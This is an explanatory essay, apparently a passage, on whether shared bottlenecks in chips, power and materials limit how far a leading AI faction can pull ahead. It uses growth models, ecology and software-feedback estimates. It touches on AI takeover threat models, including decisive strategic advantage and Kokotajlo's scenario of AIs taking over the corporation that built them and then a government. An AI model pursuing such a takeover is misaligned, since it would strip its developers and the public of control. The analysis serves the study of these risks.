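# Do shared limits on chips, energy, materials and construction cap how far a leading AI faction can pull ahead?

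## What is a lead between AI factions, and why might it keep growing?

Training and running large AI models takes buildings full of specialised chips, electricity to power them, and the mines, factories and construction crews needed to provide both. The organisations competing to build the most capable AI get much of this from the same suppliers. If AI systems later take over most research and manufacturing, these competitors will also bid against one another for copper, steel, land and robots. These shared limits might keep the leader close to its rivals, or the leader might seize the scarce resources and pull further ahead. The outcome depends partly on what being ahead means and why a lead might reinforce itself.

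A faction is a firm, state, bloc or group of AI systems that acts as one competitor with its own goals. The leader is the faction with the most productive capacity, and a laggard is one with less. For an AI company, capacity is mostly compute, the processing power available for training and running models. For a country, it is closer to total economic output. A group with high output is not a faction unless it acts as one competitor. In *Superintelligence 7*, her reading notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that all the copies of an AI program could together outproduce humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different people might control different copies.

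### Ratio, difference, share and time

Suppose the leader has 1.5 units of capacity and its only rival has 1. The lead is then 1.5 as a ratio, half a unit as a difference, and 60% as a share of the total. In time, the lead is how long the rival will need to reach 1.5 units.

These numbers can move in different directions. If each faction adds a quarter of a unit every year, the ratio falls towards 1 while the difference stays the same. If both grow by 10% a year, the ratio stays at 1.5 while the difference grows. With only two factions, the ratio determines the leader's share, but with more it doesn't. For example, a leader three times the size of each of nine rivals has only a quarter of the total.

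A lead measured in years depends on the growth rate as well as the gap in capacity. If one faction has 1.5 times the capacity of another, a shortage that cuts everyone's growth from 10% a year to 5% leaves that ratio unchanged but nearly doubles the laggard's delay, from about 4.3 years to 8.3. Years are still the natural unit for a race with a finish line. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country, treats the lead as intact if the leader stays in front until it reaches a final milestone, and in that model the spread of know-how sets the catch-up time. For shared limits the ratio is more useful, since it compares what two factions can build. "Lead" without qualification means the ratio.

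### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A faction might never use such a lead, but if it did, the result might be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The leader need not be far ahead in time. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, as Grace summarises them, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He worried that if progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts slightly later may still be far weaker when the leader finishes.

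In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) estimated how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. This is an argument by analogy, Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and he later found a mistake in it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in private discoveries with a lead in years. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind behind both cars supplies most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds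 shrinks. Research that everybody can read acts like that wind, so a leader has to produce a good part of the world's progress itself to keep its lead in time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo in effect replies that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines AIs taking over the corporation that built or bought them, and the corporation then taking over a government through lobbying and skulduggery.

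### Why a lead might widen by itself

Tom Davidson makes the economic version of the argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay, which Davidson labels speculative. He starts from ordinary exponential growth. Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both keep growing at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

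That changes if the growth rate rises with size. Davidson expects it to do so after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), once machines can do both the thinking and the physical work. A rich country today can build more machines but can't simply manufacture more workers. When machines are workers, output buys labour, the labour makes more output, and the extra output buys more labour again. The simplest equation with this property is

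dY/dt = kY²

where Y is capacity, t is time and k is a constant. Growth as a percentage of capacity is then kY, so a faction twice as big grows at twice the rate. Starting from a capacity of Y0, the solution is a hyperbola, which is why economists call this *hyperbolic growth*:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

If the factions from before start at 1.5 and 1, and k is 0.1 a year, the leader begins by growing at 15% a year and the laggard at 10%. After five years the leader has 1.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 6 and the laggard has 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the ratio has doubled from 1.5 to 3. After six years they have 15 and 2.5, a ratio of 6. The table compares this with the two milder kinds of growth.

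| After six years | Each adds 0.25 a year | Each grows 10% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's capacity | 3.0 | 2.66 | 15 |
| Laggard's capacity | 2.5 | 1.77 | 2.5 |
| Ratio (1.5 at the start) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Difference (0.5 at the start) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 12.5 |
| Leader's share (60% at the start) | 55% | 60% | 86% |
| Lead in time (same as at the start) | 2 years | 4.3 years | 3⅓ years |

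In the hyperbolic case in the bottom row, the laggard is always 3⅓ years behind, because both factions travel along the same curve and the leader is further along it. The ratio between them widens only because growth speeds up, so more of it fits into those 3⅓ years. For factions on the same path, the ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings the leader has made in the time that separates them. A footnote in Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A country whose economy is 50% bigger than its rival's is 14 years ahead if both grow at today's 3%. If doubling times later fall to two years, those 14 years hold seven doublings, so the ratio is 128 and the leader produces more than 99% of the pair's output.

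Taken literally, the formula implies that the leader's capacity becomes infinite after six years and eight months. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes in such an endpoint, and he shows that it is harder to reach than these equations suggest. Each round of improvement takes some time, and unless that time shrinks toward zero fast enough, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. Davidson's argument needs only acceleration, and Ord himself notes that AI which improves AI would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind.

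Whether growth will accelerate at all is much less certain than the algebra. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that the growth of world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years. Yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. One explanation for both facts is that, for most of history, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas, until richer families began having fewer children and broke the loop. On this account, machine workers would restore the loop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the narrower case of AI software and finds some evidence that returns to research there could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. It also cites a 2018 survey of economists whose median forecast was 2% growth a year up to 2100. That survey is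 weak evidence on its own because it predates every AI system that matters here, but Davidson concedes that most economists still don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

His own doubts are that trade makes blocs, rather than single countries, the units that grow, and that laggards can copy what the leader had to invent. Copying narrows leads regardless of what happens to the supply of chips or power.

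Even a ratio of 128 might not give a faction a decisive strategic advantage, because domination depends on more than relative capacity, especially where nuclear weapons are involved. In an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment observed that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both can threaten nuclear escalation. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani said that AI will have limited power to bring total dominance as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike, meaning the ability to hit back devastatingly after an attack.

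### Two claims about shared limits

Davidson's basic equation treats capacity as a single quantity that a faction can freely reinvest in its own growth. Real capacity consists of different things, such as chips and energy, and any of them can become a *bottleneck*, an input whose limited supply holds down output however much a faction adds of the others. When all the factions draw on the same limited supply, it is a *shared bottleneck*. There are two competing claims about shared bottlenecks.

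The levelling claim is that shared physical limits reduce differences in growth. However clever its AI, a leader still has to wait for concrete to set and factories to deliver, and if the wait is the same for everyone, the leader's growth rate has the same cap as its rivals'. According to Ord, a maximum growth rate turns accelerating growth into exponential growth, and a maximum yearly addition makes it linear. In the worked example, the ratio starts at 1.5. It climbs to about 10 and stops there if neither faction can double more than once a year, or stops at about 3.2 if neither can double more than once every two years. A cap on the growth rate therefore limits the lead but still lets it grow well beyond its starting point. Under an equal cap on yearly additions, the ratio instead drifts back towards 1.

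*Capture* means gaining control of a bottleneck, by purchase, contract, law or force, so that rivals get less of it. The capture claim is that a faction that does this grows even faster than its rivals, because the cap is no longer shared. In an example from Forethought's essay, a company automates AI research first and gets a spurt of progress. Its better demonstrations attract more investment, or its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip than anyone else could, and it uses the advantage to buy up the great majority of the world's compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national competition, describes a milder version. A country's stock of AI resources (skilled labour, water, electricity, infrastructure) grows quickly and then levels off as it reaches its limits, but it may level off later if the country can also draw on foreign resources. The model assumes this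 pattern and does not measure it.

In the simulations in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), early leads sometimes faded because technology spread or capital took time to adjust. But when feedback passed a critical threshold, even modest leads compounded into extreme dominance. This could happen without self-improving AI, because a leader that reinvested its gains in infrastructure could pull away through economic feedback alone. RAND varied its parameters across a very wide range, so the results show that both outcomes are possible, but not which one the real bottlenecks will produce.

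Many of those bottlenecks are in the supply chain that runs through many countries from raw material to a working data centre. Refiners turn quartz into very pure silicon, and other firms grow the silicon into large crystals and saw them into *wafers*, polished discs usually 30 centimetres across. The wafers go to a *fab*, or chip factory. A company that runs fabs for outside chip designers is a *foundry*, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. *Fabrication* builds circuits on the wafer in dozens of layers over several months. *Lithography* prints each layer's pattern by projecting light from a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that use it. The finished wafer holds *logic chips*, which do the arithmetic. Separate fabs, mostly those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make memory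 chips and stack them into *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which feeds data to the logic chip fast enough to keep it in use. *Advanced packaging* then joins logic and HBM on a base with very fine wiring; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The product is an *AI accelerator*, such as Nvidia's H100. Because accelerators differ in computing power, analysts often count compute in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to one H100. A large *data centre* holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators and also needs networking, cooling, transformers, and either a grid connection or its own power plant. The largest sites draw a *gigawatt* or more, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

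## When does a shared shortage even out growth, and when does it leave the gap alone?

Suppose two factions buy accelerators from the same fabs, and the fabs can't meet demand. Both factions then grow more slowly, but whether the lead shrinks, holds or keeps widening depends on how the shortage changes each faction's growth rate. A model with only two factions is enough to distinguish these cases.

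### The share equation

Let the leader's capacity grow at the rate g1 and the laggard's at g2. The ratio between them then grows at the rate g1 − g2, since growth in the laggard cancels an equal percentage of growth in the leader. If x is the leader's share of the total, the same fact in terms of shares is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g1 − g2)

How fast shares change depends on the current shares and the gap between the factions' growth rates, not on the size of the total or the average growth rate. From the same starting shares, they change as fast when the factions grow at 15% and 10% a year as when they grow at 6% and 1%. The factor x(1 − x) is a quarter when the factions are equal and close to zero when one has nearly everything, so with a constant gap in growth rates, the leader's share climbs fastest at 50% and slows as it nears 100%.

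If a leader holds 60% of the total and grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest, its share at first rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.2 points a year and takes about 84 years to reach 99%. If it grew fifty points faster, it would reach 99% in a little over eight years.

### Subtracting, scaling and capping

Some limits take the same number of percentage points off both growth rates. Wear does this if both factions lose the same fraction of their machines each year, and so does a proportional tax. Take five points from growth rates of 15% and 10%, and they become 10% and 5%. The gap is still five points, and over ten years the ratio climbs from 1.5 to about 2.5 either way. Take twelve points, and the leader still grows by 3% a year while the laggard shrinks by 2%. Even then the ratio widens at the old pace. (A bill of a fixed number of units is harder on the small. Five units a year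 costs a faction with 150 units 3.3 points of growth and a faction with 100 units 5 points, so it widens the gap.)

Less obviously, a cap on total capacity can also act as an equal subtraction. Suppose that land or energy limits total capacity, and that crowding slows everybody's growth by the same number of percentage points. Once the total stops growing, the leader can grow only at the laggard's expense, and its share rises as fast as before. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) illustrated this in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* with an imaginary bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to what they hold. This doesn't help the first depositor, because the bank takes the same fraction from both. The second depositor eventually has all the money, but from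 an equal start needs about 47,000 years to reach 99%. This kind of cap leaves the gap in growth rates unchanged, though a gap that small is no cause for worry.

Other limits multiply both growth rates by the same factor. If every factory and power line took twice as long to build, for everyone, growth of 15% and 10% would become 7.5% and 5%. The gap between the growth rates would halve to 2.5 percentage points, and after ten years the ratio of leader to laggard would be about 1.9 instead of 2.5. It would reach 2.5 after twenty years. Both factions would follow the same growth path at half the speed, so the delay helps the laggard only if it can use the extra time, for example to copy the leader's technology.

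A ceiling on the growth rate usually affects the leader first. With a ceiling of 12%, the leader slows from 15% to 12% while the laggard stays at 10%, so the gap between their growth rates falls from five points to two. If the laggard later reaches the ceiling too, the gap closes and the ratio between them stops changing. This is what stopped the ratio at about 10 in the hyperbolic example. A ceiling below the laggard's present growth rate would have kept the ratio at its starting value of 1.5. A low ceiling therefore evens out growth more than a high one does. How high the real ceilings are depends on machines and materials, so algebra can't determine it.

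None of these limits makes the ratio fall. For that, the laggard has to grow faster than the leader in percentage terms.

### Dividing a fixed yearly supply

In many shortages, suppliers can deliver only a roughly fixed number of units a year, whatever the price, until somebody builds another factory. Each faction's growth rate then depends on how many of those units it gets.

Suppose the leader has 150 accelerators, the laggard has 100, and the fabs make 100 new ones a year. If the factions split the new accelerators equally, the leader's stock grows by 33% in the first year and the laggard's by 50%. After five years they have 400 and 350, a ratio of 1.14. If they split the new supply 60 to 40, in proportion to their current stocks, both grow by 40% in the first year. After five years they have 450 and 300, so the ratio is still 1.5. If the leader gets 80 a year and the laggard 20, they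 have 550 and 200 after five years. That ratio is 2.75, and it would keep rising towards 4, the ratio in which they divide the new supply. The two stocks total 750 in all three cases, so the size of the shortage doesn't explain why the ratios differ.

If S is the yearly supply, T the combined stock and s the leader's share of the new units, the share equation becomes

dx/dt = (S/T)(s − x)

The leader's share of the stock drifts towards its share of new supply. A leader with 60% of the stock therefore needs more than 60% of the new units to increase its relative lead. If it got 55%, it would still add more units than its rival every year, but the ratio of its stock to its rival's would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3 in five years. In practice, contracts, money and politics determine who gets scarce chips and power.

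The fraction S/T sets how fast the ratio changes. In the example, S/T falls from 40% in the first year to 13% after five, because the stock has grown while the supply has stayed the same. So the 80/20 split takes five years to reach a ratio of 2.75 but twenty to reach 3.5.

### Depreciation

Chips fail or become obsolete, with much the same effect here. Suppose each faction loses a fifth of its stock every year before new units arrive. With the 80/20 split, the laggard loses 20 units and gets 20 new ones each year, so it stays at 100. The leader grows to 318 after five years and eventually approaches 400.

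| Split of new units | Ratio after five years, no losses | Losing 20% a year | Losing 50% a year | Eventual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80/20 | 2.75 | 3.18 | 3.81 | 4 |

Depreciation takes the same number of percentage points off both growth rates, but it still matters because it keeps the combined stock small. After five years of 20% annual depreciation, the total is about 420 instead of 750, so each year's supply is a larger part of it and the current split matters more. Depreciation erodes the advantage of having bought early, which helps the laggard if the current split is even and hurts it if the leader has taken over the supply.

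Losses also mean the laggard needs a minimum amount of new supply to maintain its stock. At losses of 50% a year, a faction cut off from new supply has about 3% of its stock left after five years, whereas without losses it would keep all of it.

### Competitive exclusion and the R* rule

Ecologists have studied this problem for about a century, with species in place of factions and food, light or nutrients in place of chips. Hardin used his bank to explain their best-known result, the *competitive exclusion principle*, which he stated as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that don't interbreed live in the same way in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other dies out. Hardin added that no two growth rates are ever precisely equal, so one population must always lose.

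Hardin admitted that no observation can refute the principle. If two species persist side by side, ecologists conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way. Sometimes they do find the difference. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes an experiment on two kinds of plankton with almost the same need for phosphorus. Their numbers should have drifted at random, but they settled on the same mixture from very different starting points, apparently because they use different parts of the light spectrum. The principle also can't always be used to predict which species will win. Hardin cites Thomas Park, who for more than a decade kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it wasn't always the same one.

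The ecologist David Tilman proposed a more definite rule. Each species has a level of the scarce resource, called R* ("R star"), at which its births just balance its deaths, and the species with the lowest R* displaces the others. *Chemostats and Epidemics* (Smith and Thieme, 2013) describes the same prediction for a *chemostat*, a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients.

Suppose species A eats quickly and dies quickly. At resource level R, it grows at a rate of 0.04R − 0.40 a year, so its population holds steady when R is 10. Species B eats and dies more slowly, growing at 0.02R − 0.16 a year and holding steady when R is 8. When R is 30, A grows by 80% a year and B by only 44%. As both multiply, they eat the resource down. When R is 9, A shrinks by 4% a year while B grows by 2%. B keeps growing until R falls to 8, which is too low for A to survive. The starting populations affect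 only how long this takes.

For a faction, the nearest equivalent of R* is probably the highest price for chips or power at which it can still afford to replace what wears out. A leader that grew fast on cheap supplies could be the weaker competitor once supplies become expensive. A leader whose software earns more from each chip could keep buying at prices that make its rivals shrink. The shortage doesn't even out growth in either case, because it favours the faction that can withstand the highest prices.

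The rule has done fairly well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests agreed with it, and a comment that found strong support in 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, most of the tests used phytoplankton or grassland plants because those are the easiest to experiment on.

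According to the same guide, two species can coexist on two scarce resources if each has the lower R* for one of them, and in general as many species can coexist as there are limiting resources. By analogy, a faction that uses little electricity and one that uses few chips might both last, but if exactly the same input limits both, one would eventually displace the other, as in Hardin's bank. *Phytoplankton Succession in Recurrently Fluctuating Environments* reports that when the mix of nutrients keeps shifting, each population is the best competitor some of the time, and exclusion is much more limited than under a constant supply.

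### How the growth law picks the winner

In Hardin's bank and in the R* rule, a competitor's gains are proportional to its size for any given level of the resource. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry looked at what happens otherwise. In their equation,

dc/dt = i·c^p

c is the amount of something that makes more of itself, i is its efficiency, and p is the *growth order*. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and hyperbolic if p is 2. If p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, because each extra unit adds less than the one before.

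When several such growers share one inflow, each takes a share proportional to i·c^p, so the growth order p also determines how they divide the supply. If their efficiencies are equal, they split it equally when p is 0 and in proportion to size when p is 1. When p is 2, they split it by the square of size, so a faction twice as big gets four times as much. Plant roots seem to take nutrients from the soil roughly in proportion to the plant's size, but a tall plant gets more than its proportional share of light because it shades shorter plants without losing any light to them.

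*The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) derives the long-run results for a shared inflow. To apply them to a lead, suppose the leader starts with 1.5 times the laggard's capacity, but the laggard is 1.2 times as efficient.

| Growth order p | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both survive, and the laggard ends up 1.2 times the leader's size |
| ½ | Both survive, at 1.44 to 1 in the laggard's favour |
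| 0.9 | Both survive, at about 6.2 to 1 in the laggard's favour |
| 1 | The laggard displaces the leader |
| 2 | The leader displaces the laggard |

When the growth order p is 1 or less, the head start makes no difference in the end, and only efficiency counts. In *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Karev and Koonin (2013) call the outcome "survival of everybody" when p is below 1, "survival of the fittest" when it is 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1. They also show that when p is below 1, growers end up in the same proportions whether they expand freely or under a fixed total. The law of growth keeps them together, and adding a shared limit on the total doesn't bring them any closer.

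Small departures from a growth order of 1 matter a lot when sizes are very unequal. In proposing a new way to calculate interest, Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry worked out what 5% would yield over 100 years. With ordinary compounding, every sum grows 148-fold. With a growth order of 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold.

The chemistry behind these results explains which limits even out growth. In 1986 von Kiedrowski made a short piece of DNA that copies itself. The new copy tends to stick to the old one, and a stuck pair can't copy, so growth is proportional to the square root of the amount. Each kind of strand mostly slows its own growth. For factions, this suggests that private limits even out growth better than shared ones. A leader that has used up the good sites near its own power stations, or has grown too big to manage well, slows down while its rivals don't.

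This protects the weak only up to a point, so coexistence is possible but far from automatic. Szathmáry notes in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest* that with a growth order of ½, a very small competitor's growth rate rises towards infinity, so nothing can push it out. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026), Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, including Szathmáry, regard this as an artefact of the simple equation. They modelled the pairing of strands explicitly. When strands are rare they seldom meet, so a rare type grows exponentially at a finite rate, and it dies out if that rate is below the rate at which the whole system turns over.

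According to *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, the weaker competitor dies out only if the order of growth is at least as high as the order of destruction. Depreciation at a fixed percentage a year is destruction of order 1. A laggard with a guaranteed 20 units a year (growth of order 0) therefore shrinks only until its losses equal 20, whereas one whose intake falls in proportion to its size (order 1) can shrink to nothing. But Karev and Koonin mention work in which percentage losses made extinction possible even for growers of order ½. The two results are probably compatible, because they don't conflict if those growers become exponential when rare, as in the newer model.

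Kovács and colleagues also found that scarcity can preserve variety in simulations where the supply of building blocks rose and fell. More types coexisted when supply was low, and only a handful of the fittest remained when it was high. This is the best support in this literature for the idea that a shortage evens out growth, though it applies to growers that already limit their own growth.

Their most striking result is that if only one type grows exponentially, it absorbs every increase in the total, and the amounts of the others stay the same. This can happen even if it copies itself more slowly than they do. If one faction could keep expanding in proportion to its size while its rivals ran into diminishing returns, new fabs and power plants built to relieve the shortage would mostly add to that faction. The rivals would survive without growing.

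Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, concluded that slower-than-exponential growers can drive out exponential ones, and that the reverse is impossible in principle. Kovács and colleagues also find that slower-than-exponential growers can sometimes drive out an exponential one, but they dispute that the reverse is impossible. This disagreement seems to depend on how a competitor behaves when it is tiny. Similarly, a very small faction grows quickly if it can still find cheap chips, cheap power and technology to copy, but not if a serious attempt to compete needs a minimum scale.

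When the growth order, p, is above 1, being first is an advantage. When p is 2, the competitor with the larger product of efficiency and starting size wins. A leader with 60% of the total loses only to a rival more than 1.5 times as efficient, and a leader with 90% only to one more than nine times as efficient. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* calls this a "once-forever" decision, because a better competitor that turns up later can't get started. Some biologists suggest that the near-universal genetic code may have won this way, by being common early on.

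A head start doesn't by itself settle the contest, though, when growth accelerates only mildly with size. With a growth order of 1.2, a head start of 1.5 to 1 is equivalent to only about an 8% advantage in efficiency, so the laggard in the table, which is 20% more efficient, would still win. With an order of 1.5, it would narrowly lose.

It is unclear which growth order would suit AI factions. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry mention the economist Brian Arthur's view that resource-based firms tend to have diminishing returns and knowledge-based firms increasing returns. An AI faction would be both, so its research might push its growth order above 1 while its mines and building sites pulled it below 1.

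### Where the analogy fails

Factions trade, so the competitor may be a bloc rather than a single country. In an example from Forethought's essay, the United States has 25% of world output, and under hyperbolic growth the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Unlike plankton, factions can also anticipate later moves. In the essay's example of 100 people with equal shares, 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect the second split may refuse to join the first bloc.

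Factions can also store supplies, whereas most of the competitors in these models use supplies as they arrive. A laggard that loses 20 units a year and has 60 in storage can replace its losses for three years without a delivery, so a brief shortage need not ruin it. Stored chips lose value as better ones come out, so stockpiling protects less against a chip shortage than against a copper shortage. A rich leader can also stockpile, and if it buys up the surplus in good years, its rivals no longer benefit from those years.

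Factions can also fight, whereas in the R* rule competitors harm each other only by using up the resource. Some microbes do release substances that poison their rivals, but factions have many more ways to take or destroy what others own. Suppose the leader has 150 units and the laggard has 100. If the leader buys 30 more, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. If it instead destroys 30 of the laggard's units, the ratio rises to 2.1, and if it seizes them, to 2.6. The laggard could also destroy 30 of the leader's units, which would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. An equal split of the new supply would take three years to lower it that far.

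## How far ahead can a faction get on the same hardware?

A faction can be far ahead of a rival with the same number of chips, because better software gets more out of each one. By 2026, matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about one 700th of the training compute originally needed, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects estimates of this algorithmic progress, which range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model size and how much of the training process each estimate covers. At 3 times a year, a faction six months ahead in software gets 1.7 times as much from each chip as its rival, and at 10 times a year it gets 3.2 times as much.

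Whether a software lead grows depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next, and on whether that search also needs more chips.

### The software feedback loop

AI systems already do part of this searching. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

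Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. Those researchers find further improvements, which let the same chips run even more. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas these companies now employ thousands. This loop needs no new factories, so it can run faster than one that depends on making more chips.

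The main limit on how far a faction can get ahead on the same hardware is that software improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency in the formula reaches infinity after eight months. If each takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

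If two factions have identical hardware and the leader starts one month earlier, the leader will have made seven doublings after seven months in the accelerating case. The laggard, six months in, will have made four, so the leader will be running 128 researchers and the laggard 16. In the fizzling case, both will have made two doublings by then. The leader is ahead only for the month after each of its doublings, and the doublings come further apart each time.

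The usual measure of this is the *returns to research*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

Even a fizzle can produce a large temporary lead. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and software improves about 30-fold in the first year. A rival with the same hardware that automates its research a year after the leader starts five doublings behind, a ratio of 32. Over the next year the leader makes two more doublings and the rival makes five, so the ratio falls to 4, and then to 2 a year later.

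Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measure the effect of each change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. All these estimates cover years when hardware was also improving, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra compute.

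At present the loop seems too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would do so only if a one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from multiple benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they see signs that it is rising.

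### What more researchers achieve with the same compute

Researchers have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A faction with millions of AI researchers and no more chips than before might just have a long queue of experiments waiting for chips.

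Economists describe such a situation with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. Whether fixed compute limits research effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and research effort has a ceiling however much labour a faction adds, but there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above.

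In the table, γ is ½, compute is fixed, and today's research effort is set to 1. The last column compares a leader with 10,000 times today's labour to a laggard with 1,000 times.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | Ceiling | Leader's effort relative to laggard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.08 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | about 30 | 1.5 |
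| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none | 9.6 |

The results for the lowest and highest elasticity differ by less than a factor of 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 133 with a thousand times. The early effects of automation may therefore not reveal which case applies. The last column shows how the levelling claim could hold for software. At an elasticity of 0.7, a leader with ten times its rival's AI workforce does only 8% more research, because both are limited by the same number of chips.

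Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into an equation for the growth of software efficiency, A:

dA/dt = θA^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ). With a fixed number of chips, the AI workforce grows in proportion to A, so in the long run this equation becomes the replicator equation dc/dt = i·c^p from the previous section. The growth order p determines whether a head start widens, and it depends on the elasticity.

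| Elasticity σ | Growth order p | A software lead on equal hardware keeps widening if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ | (1 − γ)r is above 1 |
| Below 1 | φ | φ is above 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because software progress would then accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers. If they are right, an elasticity below 1 eventually shrinks the ratio between the factions, since both do about the same amount of research but the leader works on harder problems. For example, if φ is ½ and the leader's software starts out ten times as efficient as the laggard's, it will be only 1.85 times as efficient by the time the laggard's software has improved 36-fold.

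All this assumes equal hardware. In the formula, doubling a faction's compute doubles its ceiling, so when the elasticity is low, the surest way to do more research than a rival is to have more chips.

### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

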